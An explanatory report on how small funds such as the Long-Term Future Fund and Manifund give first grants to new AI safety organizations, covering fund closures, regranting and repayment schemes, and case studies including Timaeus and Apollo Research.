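# How small funds seed new AI safety organizations before major funders commit

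## Small funders, large funders and the gap between them

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies, universities and governments do some of this work, and small nonprofits that depend on donations do much of the rest. A handful of large donors supply most of the money for these nonprofits, but a new organization usually has to start without their support. Its first outside grant tends to be between a few thousand dollars and about $150,000, and has often come from a small fund that can't afford to support the group once it grows.

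The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported giving more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and has often been a new group's second funder. Most of the money it distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and part-time evaluators advise on the grants.

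Two much smaller funders have specialized in funding new organizations before major funders do. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly for work on AI risk, from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity at the center of the effective altruism movement. Manifund, a nonprofit founded by Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg in 2023, runs a platform where anyone can post a proposal or read who funded one and why. Some of its money passes through regrantors, who decide how to grant a budget provided by someone else.

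Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on November 1, gives the funders' sizes. The average grant here is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Number | Average grant | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | about $1.8M | $1B |
| SFF | $35M | 88 | about $390,000 | $64M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | about $41,000 | $8M |
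| LTFF | $1.2M | 20 | about $58,000 | $4M (with its successor) |

Manifund, one of the funders on the list, calls many of these figures best guesses, and some dollars are counted twice because large funders give to smaller ones. The orders of magnitude are reliable enough. LTFF gave out unusually little in 2025, compared with $5–6 million a year through 2024.

Coefficient does sometimes make small grants, the smallest around $12,000. In 2025 it ran an open call for technical safety research, with roughly $40 million for everything from credits for using AI models to seed funding for new research organizations. But small grants take a lot of staff time. Manifund estimates that about 75 Coefficient employees work on AI safety. For them to give away $1 billion in a year, each would have to grant about $13 million. In $50,000 grants, that is about 270 each, more than one every working day. Peter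 Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in a forum discussion that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding. Staff time was still the main limit in September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

New groups are hard for a large funder to assess and pay. A new group has no results to read, so the grantmaker has to judge a person and a plan, which can take longer than renewing a grant to a lab with five years of papers. It often has no legal status either, and foundations find it easiest to pay registered charities. A registered charity can receive and handle the money for the group, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, but this takes time to set up. Even if the idea is good, the group may want only $40,000, which hardly justifies weeks of attention from a grantmaker responsible for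 $13 million of the budget.

Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) wrote in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that LTFF specialized in early-stage projects rather than established organizations. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them for about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each. Zhang and Parikh knew of no other funder in the effective altruism world that had made as many small grants in that time.

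Their account also complicates the picture of a small fund seeding organizations. To show donors what additional money would fund, they described twenty fictional grants blended from real applications. Most pay for one person's time, study or travel, and none pays to start an organization. LTFF was also not very independent of the large funder. About 40% of its money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 was adding two dollars for every dollar that other donors gave. When donations ran short that year, the managers raised the average score an application needed from 2.5 to 2.9, on a scale from −5 to +5, so an application that would have been funded in June could be rejected in August.

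### The case for early money

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lowe Lundin, 2026), the post that introduced LTFF's successor, makes the fullest argument for this kind of grant. It argues that someone thinking of starting a safety organization has to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a secure job, and most people sensibly take the job. If a small amount of money is reliably available at the start, more of them will try.

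Lundin writes that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders don't make grants of that size. This is the least supported step in the argument. Lundin doesn't count the pilots that ran with such a sum or failed to run without it, and he was asking for donations in the same post. The claim is still plausible, since $25,000 pays for one person for a few months.

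Large funders need an organization that can hire people and spend a $5 million grant, and most such organizations began with small grants. A founder with a long enough record can skip that step, as when Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organization, more or less from its founding, but few founders have such a record.

Organizations take time to hire, plan and grow, so if much more money is coming, the groups that will spend it have to exist beforehand. Lundin cites Nan Ransohoff, who estimates that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending and thinks the next 12 to 18 months matter disproportionately. Coefficient similarly reasons that money is worth more to its grantees now than in two years.

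This part depends on the new funding arriving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year in new giving, but Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this projection assumed Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on his draft reported a 10% estimate from Claude for the chance of such a fall, and would have guessed higher. If it happened, groups that had started because they expected much more funding would be competing for a shrinking pool of money. The point about founders and safe jobs would still stand, but there would be much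 less reason to hurry.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

LTFF acted on this argument for nine years before its managers closed the fund. By Lundin's count, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. Manifund found only 700 of these grants, worth $30.6 million, in the public database. The fund also published no written account of its grants after the report covering grants through March 2024, so outsiders have little information about its last two years.

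Caleb Parikh (2026), speaking only for himself, gave two reasons for the LTFF's closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others were making AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several funders were making many. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several donors fund projects together.

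Parikh also had friction with the host charity, CEA. The grants that most excited Parikh were often awkward ones to individuals, companies, or work close to policy advocacy. These took a lot of legal effort and exposed CEA to legal and reputational risk, and over time Parikh began to shape decisions around what CEA could comfortably handle. Parikh thinks this trade-off is reasonable for CEA, but didn't want to keep making it. The complaint matters because a small fund is supposed to be useful for the unusual cases that a big institution finds hard to process.

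About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million as a seed grant for the successor. Lightcone waived its fees on the larger transfer because Habryka was involved on both sides of it. A reader replied that the fees mattered less than the conflict of interest over who would end up with the money in such a small field.

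The successor is the Transformative AI Fund, also at EA Funds. As with LTFF, anyone can apply at any time without an introduction, whether as an individual, a new organization or an existing one with a new project. Grants will typically be below $150,000. Lundin expects few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. He also expects most grants to achieve little, with an occasional large success making up for the rest.

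The two funds differ most in who makes grant decisions. LTFF relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their week running organizations or doing research. Parikh defends that design, arguing that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work and rarely form deep views of their own. Lundin runs the new fund full-time and credits a sister animal welfare fund's recent success to its move to full-time leadership. Neither offers much evidence beyond experience. A full-time head should at least answer applicants faster, although in the autumn the application form still carried a warning about longer waits than usual.

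Lundin promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge the fund by those rather than by the launch post. Donors can't do that yet, since no report seems to have appeared by early December and Manifund found none of the fund's grants in the public database on November 1. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the fund either, according to its *Transformative AI Fund* page. If the fund's grants are the same average size as LTFF's were, the $0.9 million will pay for about twenty, compared with the 100 to 200 a year that LTFF used to make.

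### Whether the gap persists

Parikh and Lundin published on the same day, and their posts are in tension. If other funders now make many small grants, it isn't obvious why a new fund is needed to make more. Lundin argues that the field lacks organizations, and that it has plenty of ways to find and train people but far fewer ways to start organizations.

Parikh is right about the large supply of small grants. BlueDot Impact, which began as a provider of AI safety courses, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, nearly all of them that year. It decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for individuals and early-stage groups. SFF's speculation grants, which it makes quickly ahead of its main rounds, draw on budgets of about $20 million in total. Even Coefficient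 launched a call for founders in September, Project Tailwind, with "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million. Applicants at that stage need no legal entity, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Some of the small funders' money comes from a large funder. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it also handed BlueDot its own career grants program. Paying another organization to make small grants is one way for a large funder to deal with a shortage of staff. It works, but some of the new small funders would all suffer if Coefficient changed its mind.

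Lundin's point still holds, because most of BlueDot's money goes to individuals and short projects. By November it had given $5.65 million to people changing careers. Its seed grants, which are for starting a new project or organization, range from $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot lists 19 of them, totaling $1.5 million. Tailwind's $200,000 minimum rules out a team that wants $25,000 to test its idea, and Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission.

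There is some direct evidence of unmet demand in that range. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders of a new funding database argued that established funders would probably absorb much of the incoming money, while a "massive long tail" of smaller projects fell below their thresholds or outside their networks. They then ran a $1 million round. According to Manifund, 581 projects applied and 33 received about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, nearly three times as many as were funded. Not all of these were from new organizations, and some may have found money elsewhere, but the ratio suggests that the gap has not closed.

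The funding gap has moved, though. Someone who wants $10,000 for a project is now well served, and a team that wants $1 million can apply to the largest funder before forming a legal entity. Funding is thin for new organizations seeking roughly $20,000 to $200,000. Only a few funders work in that range, and one of them has not yet published a grant.

More money there might still produce fewer organizations than Lundin hopes, because founders may be scarcer than funds. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page names top talent as the bottleneck, and the team behind the call is paying bounties to people who refer successful founders. Favaloro, too, was surprised at how few excellent grants were ready to make when Open Philanthropy looked for ones it had missed. Lundin grants that money can't create founders, but he is betting on people who would start something if the first few months were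 less frightening, and nobody has counted them. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) offers a little evidence about them from a two-week program in San Francisco for would-be founders of safety organizations. The first two days of advertising brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. By the fifth day, after a lot of direct searching, the organizers had filled thirty places and were turning people away.

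## How a first grant is made and how it reaches larger funders

A Manifund regrant is the easiest kind of first grant to follow because the proposal, amount and reasons are all public. Under the procedure Manifund described when it launched the program in 2023, a donor gives money to the charity behind the site and divides it among regrantors, who can each spend their share without consulting anyone. A regrantor usually starts by talking to a possible recipient, though anyone can post a proposal on the site and hope that a regrantor reads it. The regrantor decides on an amount and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission, then pay it. Other regrantors can add money.

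Manifund also acts as fiscal sponsor, getting the grant agreement signed and sending the money, so a group with no legal status doesn't have to find a sponsor itself. Many donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, accounts that mostly pay out only to established charities. Without a sponsor, they couldn't use that money to fund an independent researcher.

The program has stayed small, as the figures from the 2023 launch and from Manifund (2026) show.

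| Year | Regrantors | Budget for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 | $50,000–$400,000 | about $2M planned |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2M granted |
| 2026, minimum plan | 10–15 | $100,000, with top-ups | $2M |
| 2026, target | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5M |

The regranting budgets up to mid-2026 totaled $5.2 million, less than LTFF granted in the year to March 2023. The program got faster. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation, and by 2025 it could put money in a recipient's bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation. In 2026 it also invited donors with at least $50,000, particularly employees of AI companies, to become regrantors of their own money.

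At LTFF, by contrast, several managers scored each application, and the fund paid for those with a high enough average. Averaging favors applications that nobody dislikes. Suppose three managers gave a strange proposal scores of 5, 1 and 1 on LTFF's scale. The average would be 2.3, below even the fund's old bar of 2.5, whereas a regrantor who agreed with the first manager could fund it the same day. Manifund (2025) sees this freedom as an advantage because it practices hits-based giving, which bets on occasional large successes, as Lundin is doing. But it also lets a single regrantor fund a bad idea, and a founder with no contacts may do better with an open application that somebody has to read.

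### What a larger funder learns from a first grant

With a few months' pay from a first grant, a founder can produce some results for a larger funder to read along with the plan. Jesse Hoogland, who founded the research group Timaeus with Manifund's help, told Manifund (2026) that the grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise would have.

Larger funders can also learn from the public explanation what a named expert thinks of the applicant. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind the Timaeus grant, had mentored Hoogland and knew things about him that a donor couldn't have learned from the proposal. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) calls this the sweet spot for regranting because donors can easily find out that Hubinger is an expert, but only Hubinger knows which of his former students deserve money.

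Richardson treats several backers as extra evidence that a project is worth funding. Four regrantors backed Timaeus, but according to Manifund, two of them added their money because of Hubinger's endorsement. The four grants are therefore weaker evidence for a larger funder than four independent judgments would be.

Other funders learn very little from some regrants. In a note to Richardson's review, Chen wrote that the less suitable ones were for more than $100,000, went to an established organization, and came from a single regrantor who was extremely busy. Other funders already know what they think of an established organization, so one more grant doesn't change their minds. One of Richardson's examples, a $200,000 grant to the research organization Epoch AI for a new test of AI models, had the further problem that most of the proposal was confidential.

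A first grant can also get a project noticed. Gavin Leech had co-written a well-received survey of AI safety research in 2023 and wanted to update it for 2024. He asked for $8,000 for a basic version or up to $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, quickly gave a total of $9,000. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy then came across the proposal through a forum post by Manifund, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000 through Manifund's site, and the survey came out in December 2024.

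A small public grant led to money from the largest funder within months, with hardly any extra work for the applicant. But the success was modest. The updated survey attracted about half as many upvotes as the first, and Nanda was less sure than Richardson that the grant had been a particularly good one. The fuller version was supposed to include a polished report for policymakers, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund the report and Leech didn't produce it. The leftover money went toward the 2025 edition.

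Manifund later told a more impressive version of the story, writing that Nanda had given $8,000 and that a forum post "led Coefficient Giving to fund the rest". According to Richardson's more detailed account, Open Philanthropy supplied less than a fifth of the $26,000. Both accounts come from Manifund, which used them to raise money, so neither is more independent than the other. Richardson's is safer to rely on because it gives the full breakdown.

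### Why funders wait for one another

Startup investors want to invest early because an early dollar buys a larger share of the company. Donors get no share, so if someone else will fund a good project, a donor who waits still sees it happen and can spend the money on something else. Manifund (2026) uses the term "funder chicken" for the resulting standoff, in which funders wait while the founder keeps fundraising.

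Manifund asked its 2025 regrantors to look for projects that Open Philanthropy didn't already know about, because neither Manifund nor its donors wanted to fund work that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. This rule makes sense for each donor, but if everyone follows it, an obviously good project can wait longer for its first $50,000 than an obscure one.

A reader of Manifund's post on the problem suggested that large funders should repay small ones. For example, a small funder would give a new group $50,000 right away, and if Coefficient later granted the group $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. The group would still end up with $500,000 in all, but would get the first $50,000 much sooner. The small funder would also have a reason to look for projects that Coefficient will probably like, instead of having to avoid them.

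To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fund with $1 million makes 20 grants of $50,000 to new groups. Larger funders take over funding 8 of the groups and repay their first grants, so the fund gets back $400,000, which pays for 8 more. If larger funders kept taking over 40% of the groups, repayments from those 8 would pay for about 3 more, and so on, until the original $1 million had started about 33 groups instead of 20.

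The additional groups aren't free, because the repayments come out of money that the larger funders could have spent on something else. The reader who proposed the scheme thought it made sense if small funders were faster and did more good with each dollar. A more serious problem seems to be that a fund that relies on repayment will be tempted to pick whatever the large funders already like, since the strange projects a small fund is supposed to be good at finding may never bring any repayment.

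### Speculation grants and Lightcone Commons

SFF already has a system like this. Its main round runs only once a year, so it gives some people budgets to make speculation grants in the meantime. In the main round, SFF judges those grants and credits the people whose choices it backs. Applicants generally need a speculation grant to be considered in the main round on equal terms, though the evaluators can make exceptions.

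The main round uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes in its grant announcements. Each evaluator estimates how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, given how much the applicant has already received. A program then takes the evaluators in turn, each time assigning some money to the applicant for which that evaluator thinks it would be most valuable. The donors decide how much money to allocate to each evaluator, and can see the resulting grants before they commit anything. One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a group funded, as with a regrantor, but here the donor can read the reasoning first.

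Oliver Habryka helped build the S-process and is proud of it, but came to think that SFF's managers were too cautious and had too many opinions about what it could fund. In a 2026 conversation with Chen, he said that SFF had just blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organizations. He said about 25 groups had been counting on the money. He guessed that the decision delayed $5–6 million in grants, but said it could be anywhere from $3 million to $10 million.

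Habryka was planning a competing platform at the time, and nobody from SFF took part in the conversation. Chen also warns that the AI-edited transcript sometimes distorts what the speakers meant. If the account is roughly right, though, the system has a weakness. Speculation grants exist so that groups don't have to wait for the main round, but a small board could cut off a whole category of groups from these grants at once.

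Habryka launched his platform, Lightcone Commons, in the summer of 2026. It also runs on the S-process, but is open to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year, and no donor or evaluator can veto another's grants. Lightcone Commons planned to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others put in as much, Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and LTFF offered about $2 million. Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators.

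Donors who want to fund the same group share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round. Suppose one donor has $3 million and wants a group to receive up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. The larger donor pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller donor pays $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. Because donors pay together, they have much less to gain from waiting for others to fund the group. An evaluator could still rank a favorite group low and hope that others will pay for it, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), one of the platform's evaluators, thinks in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that anyone who gamed the process like this would be obvious.

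The platform also repays early grants. A donor can give someone a budget for immediate grants, much like a Manifund regrantor's. If that person gives a group $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to the group goes back into the budget. Habryka also encourages donors to repay part of the money when a group narrowly misses out on funding, which should make people less afraid to back something unusual. He limited these immediate grants in the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to have some money within two weeks of applying.

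Lightcone Commons also imported recent applications from LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, which may matter just as much to new groups. Someone who had asked a small fund for $30,000 could come to the attention of people spending Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money without having received a grant. Specialist funds can also take part. For example, people who use Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* apply both to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought and to the general round.

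The first round's results were due by October 23, and Lightcone Commons has announced on its website that the grants are decided. Groups that applied after the August deadline should hear back around January 23, 2027. One reader complained that a wait of two to five months was slow compared with other major funders. Habryka replied that the average would be closer to two months and he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027.

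### Who should make the decisions

Manifund and Habryka both prefer to give grantmaking budgets to people whose main work is something else. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone who works in a field tends to know a few people worth funding and can start with them, while a professional with millions to give away has already funded the best ideas. It's also easier to give a talented person a budget, and increase it if they choose well, than to hire and train them.

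Habryka objects more strongly to professional grantmakers. He told Chen that grantmaking doesn't benefit from specialization and that full-time grantmakers suffer from not experiencing the work they judge. He thinks Open Philanthropy used to stay on track because many of its grantmakers also did and published their own research, which he says has stopped.

The Transformative AI Fund instead hired Lundin to run it full-time. Some of the best evidence for that choice comes from part-time grantmakers. A few weeks after the first Manifund regrantors got their budgets in 2023, they were making grants more slowly than Manifund had expected. Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF four times, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a first filter. SFF asks its evaluators for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time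 than that, sometimes several times more, and still wrote that the process "was clearly breaking down".

Some compromises give individual grantmakers more support. When Manifund launched its program, a commenter who had worked on both LTFF and other grants recommended paying regrantors, letting them work in teams, and employing one full-time person to gather information for all of them. Lightcone Commons does something similar. Its staff read and rate every application first, and evaluators can ignore subjects they know nothing about. But this gives the staff some of the influence meant for the evaluators, and one reader of the announcement asked how much the staff's ratings would affect where the money went.

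Manifund's argument about the first $100,000 works best for the grants it was designed for, which are small and go to people the regrantor already knows or can quickly get to know. It is much less useful for an open application process like LTFF's, where presumably none of the managers had met many of the applicants, and someone had to find time to read the applications.

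## What became of the early grants

Timaeus, the best-known group that Manifund helped to start, began as a proposal for six months of research. In mid-2023 Jesse Hoogland and three collaborators posted a plan on Manifund to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach they called developmental interpretability. They suspected that much of this structure appears in sudden jumps, like water freezing, and wanted to test this in several kinds of model. They had no other funding for the project, but had sent similar requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, another program whose largest funder was Tallinn.

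The team had also run a summit that year on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the plan, and SFF gave the summit's organizers $20,000. Hoogland calls the Manifund money the group's first research funding, probably correctly, and the group later received much larger sums.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | SFF | $426,000 |
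| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $29,400 |
| 2024 | SFF | $343,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108M, plus $52M conditional |

The funders' own records differ a little from Manifund's (2026) account. Manifund describes the late-2023 money as one $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but SFF lists the Lightspeed part separately. The 2024 figure comes from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). For 2025, Manifund reports two grants from Coefficient, of $2 million and $1.5 million. *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, a record from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists two grants totaling $1,557,000. Manifund's $1.5 million may be that total and the $2 million a later grant, but the foundation's figure is safer to use.

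In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that also took in researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Coefficient's grant to Resolution was its largest ever for AI safety, though the last $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. According to Resolution, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, so a large funder can move fast when it already knows the people. The committed portion includes a small budget for regrants, the kind of funding that Timaeus started on.

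### What the first grant changed

Hoogland is "pretty sure" that the Manifund grant played a significant role in winning the SFF money, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Richardson, writing for Manifund, thinks the later funding would probably have come anyway. Richardson's view is more convincing because it goes against Manifund's interest, and because the team had applied to SFF before any regrantor gave it money, so SFF's evaluators would have read the application regardless. They also consider how much an applicant has already raised, so the regrants could have made SFF's grant slightly smaller.

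Early funding therefore probably led to a start some months sooner, with a bit more financial security. Manifund argues that this is worth a lot, citing a forecast, *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it automates its own research, so three months gained by a safety project could matter. But a project that starts three months earlier in 2023 won't necessarily be three months ahead years later, because its pace will also depend on whom it hires and how much money it has by then.

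Timaeus's next request on Manifund was much less successful. In 2024 it asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680, about 12%. Timaeus (2026) reported in a closing update that it never built the planned detector for hidden "backdoors" in models or did the planned study of jailbreaks that use very long prompts. It started the other two projects. One led to a position paper and further research, and the other contributed to a study that Timaeus didn't publish, partly because other researchers had reached some of the same ideas first.

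Timaeus blames both the missing money and changes in its priorities, which are normal in research. SFF, AISI and Coefficient covered the rest of its costs. So within about a year, Timaeus no longer depended much on small donors, which is roughly what should happen if a first grant works.

### The 53-fold return

Manifund also calculated what the first grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Donors gave the group $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what donors gave. At that rate, the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund had regranted in total.

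This calculation is fairer than it might look, because it counts every other regrant as worth nothing, but the margin is small. The first row below is Manifund's own calculation, and the other rows show how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of $160M (Manifund) | 53 | $7.6M |
| 20% of the firm $108M | 36 | $5.15M |
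| 20% of $160M, with dilution | 27 | $3.9M |
| 20% of the firm $108M, with dilution | 18 | $2.6M |
| 50% of $160M | 133 | $19M |

When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it, which is called dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year but leaves out dilution. If that fraction was a fifth, for example, the 2023 donors would have kept 80% of their original stake after the 2024 round, 64% after 2025 and 51% after 2026.

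The 20% credit to Timaeus is a guess too. Of the seven founders that Resolution names, four came from Timaeus and three from AISI, so giving Timaeus half the credit would be defensible. Manifund chose a lower figure because Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, may deserve much of the credit. Resolution's research directors report to Irving. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14%, the regrant no longer covers Manifund's whole budget, even without dilution.

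A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a cost as a return. A startup's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect, whereas Resolution's $160 million is money that Coefficient could have spent on other safety work. Resolution's founders say that all of their research bets could fail, although they would also consider it useful to find out why aligning AI is hard. If nothing useful comes of the work, the first grant to Timaeus will have helped attract $160 million that would have been better spent elsewhere.

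The research would be better evidence. Richardson points to numerous papers, talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and signs that the sudden jumps are real and important. That seems enough to say that the original six-month question got a favorable answer. But Richardson admits to not being well placed to judge the research agenda, and none of this yet shows that any AI system is safer.

### Apollo Research

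Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, by contrast had a major funder before it raised money through Manifund. It launched in May 2023 with eight people and received $1,535,480 toward its startup costs the next month, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. When a commenter on Manifund asked about its finances, Apollo disclosed that grant along with about $500,000 in speculation grants from SFF and less than $200,000 from others. The $310,000 it first raised through Manifund that summer was in addition to these funds. Manifund now calls this regrant "less exciting" than some of its others because Apollo already had other funding.

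Apollo could still use the money. It had enough to pay its current team for about a year, but wanted to fill three more positions that no other funder had covered. It had also run into "funder chicken", in which several funders assumed that others would fill the gap. According to Chen's account in Richardson's review, Manifund's own regrantors hesitated in the same way over both Apollo and Timaeus.

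Some people worried that Apollo was growing too fast. Apollo replied that growing too slowly was the bigger risk. It had more experiments planned than people to run them, many of the team had worked together before, and several had managed others. It also argued that growing too fast would be easier to fix, since it could pause hiring at any time but needed about three months to hire someone. Apollo expected to have 15 to 30 people by the following June if it found the money. By 2026 it had around 40 and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Growth doesn't seem to have broken the organization, although it might have done just as well growing more slowly.

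A small funder came before Open Philanthropy, but it funded Apollo's founder rather than Apollo itself. In July 2022, LTFF gave Marius Hobbhahn $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside a PhD. ARM Fund, an AI-only fund that LTFF's team set up in 2023, reports on its page *Marius Hobbhahn* that Hobbhahn published several papers with leading researchers and later founded Apollo.

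The stipend may well have helped, but Hobbhahn already had a good record of publishing safety research, which was one of LTFF's reasons for the grant. Without the stipend, he might have built the same reputation more slowly. Any credit LTFF deserves for Apollo is for supporting him about a year before there was an organization to fund. Open Philanthropy could then skip the usual small first grant.

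### Neuronpedia, Eleos AI and ChinaTalk

Three of the other successes that Manifund advertises began with much smaller sums. One of them, Neuronpedia, received its first funding in July 2023, a $2,500 regrant to develop a game about AI safety. It later dropped the game and built open-source tools for looking inside AI models, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used. LTFF and SFF were among its later funders.

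In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first welfare evaluations that an AI developer officially commissioned, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to Eleos, given the year between them and Long's existing reputation and good contacts at the AI companies.

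ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Two regrantors gave it about $37,000 over 2023 and 2024, when two people were running it part-time on $35,000 a year. The grants let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk has since grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and it now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient and others.

ChinaTalk was already established, with 26,000 subscribers, when it received its first regrant. Manifund says ChinaTalk had never had outside funding. Becker's explanation was that philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. A small funder can be useful in such a case even if the project has been running for years.

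### Organizations that LTFF funded early

Lundin writes in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that many organizations received their first check from LTFF, but doesn't name them there. LTFF's team highlights some of its grants in ARM Fund's *Grants*. The clearest example is $195,000 in seed funding for Leap Laboratories, a new organization for interpretability research, which tries to understand the inner workings of AI models. The list doesn't cover what came of the money. Most of the other grants on it paid for individuals or for particular pieces of research.

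In 2021 LTFF granted up to $200,000 to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, it did so because Krueger's job offer had come after many deadlines for student funding, and because the group his lab was joining had only about two graphics processors per student. LTFF expected SFF to like the lab as well, so the two funds agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to Krueger would go back to LTFF. This was a small-scale version of the repayment scheme that a Manifund reader proposed years later. Krueger already had a faculty position, so LTFF took less risk than it would have with a group that had no institutional support.

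LTFF also gave $316,000 in June 2022 to MATS, a program that pairs junior safety researchers with experienced mentors. The grant paid for the program's second round, although LTFF is sometimes associated with the start of MATS. Open Philanthropy had supported the second round that April and then gave $1,538,000 for the third, according to the copy of its grant record in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*. LTFF's best claim to an early role is a $60,000 grant in 2021 to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, where MATS began. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the June 2022 grant among highlights chosen from 327 grants. ARM Fund's *Viktor Warlop and Oliver Zhang* credits MATS alumni with publishing at top conferences and starting nonprofits.

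In February 2022, LTFF gave $200,000 to Austin Chen, who later founded Manifund, and two co-founders to spend four months building Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Linch Zhang, who recommended the grant, saw it mainly as an investment in a strong software team. Zhang is one of the few funders to have published second thoughts about a grant. By June 2023, Zhang liked the product and was excited about the team's experiments with regranting, but had become less sure of the grant's overall value because money was much scarcer than when it was made.

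Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF while also working at Open Philanthropy, warned readers not to treat an LTFF grant as a sign that Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund the same applicant. This may have been a routine disclaimer, but it is still some evidence against the idea that a first grant from LTFF made a group likely to receive a larger one.

### The grants that nobody advertises

Manifund chose its success stories in hindsight, by asking Claude to rank its past regrants by how well they had turned out and writing up the top five and the eighth. It argues that a few successes can prove the program's value because giving is hits-based.

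The successes of early grantees count in a fund's favor only if the grants caused them. A fund that gave stipends to a hundred promising researchers picked at random would probably also have a few founders among them three years later. A donor can't tell from a list of successes whether the fund made a difference, or how often a first grant leads to anything.

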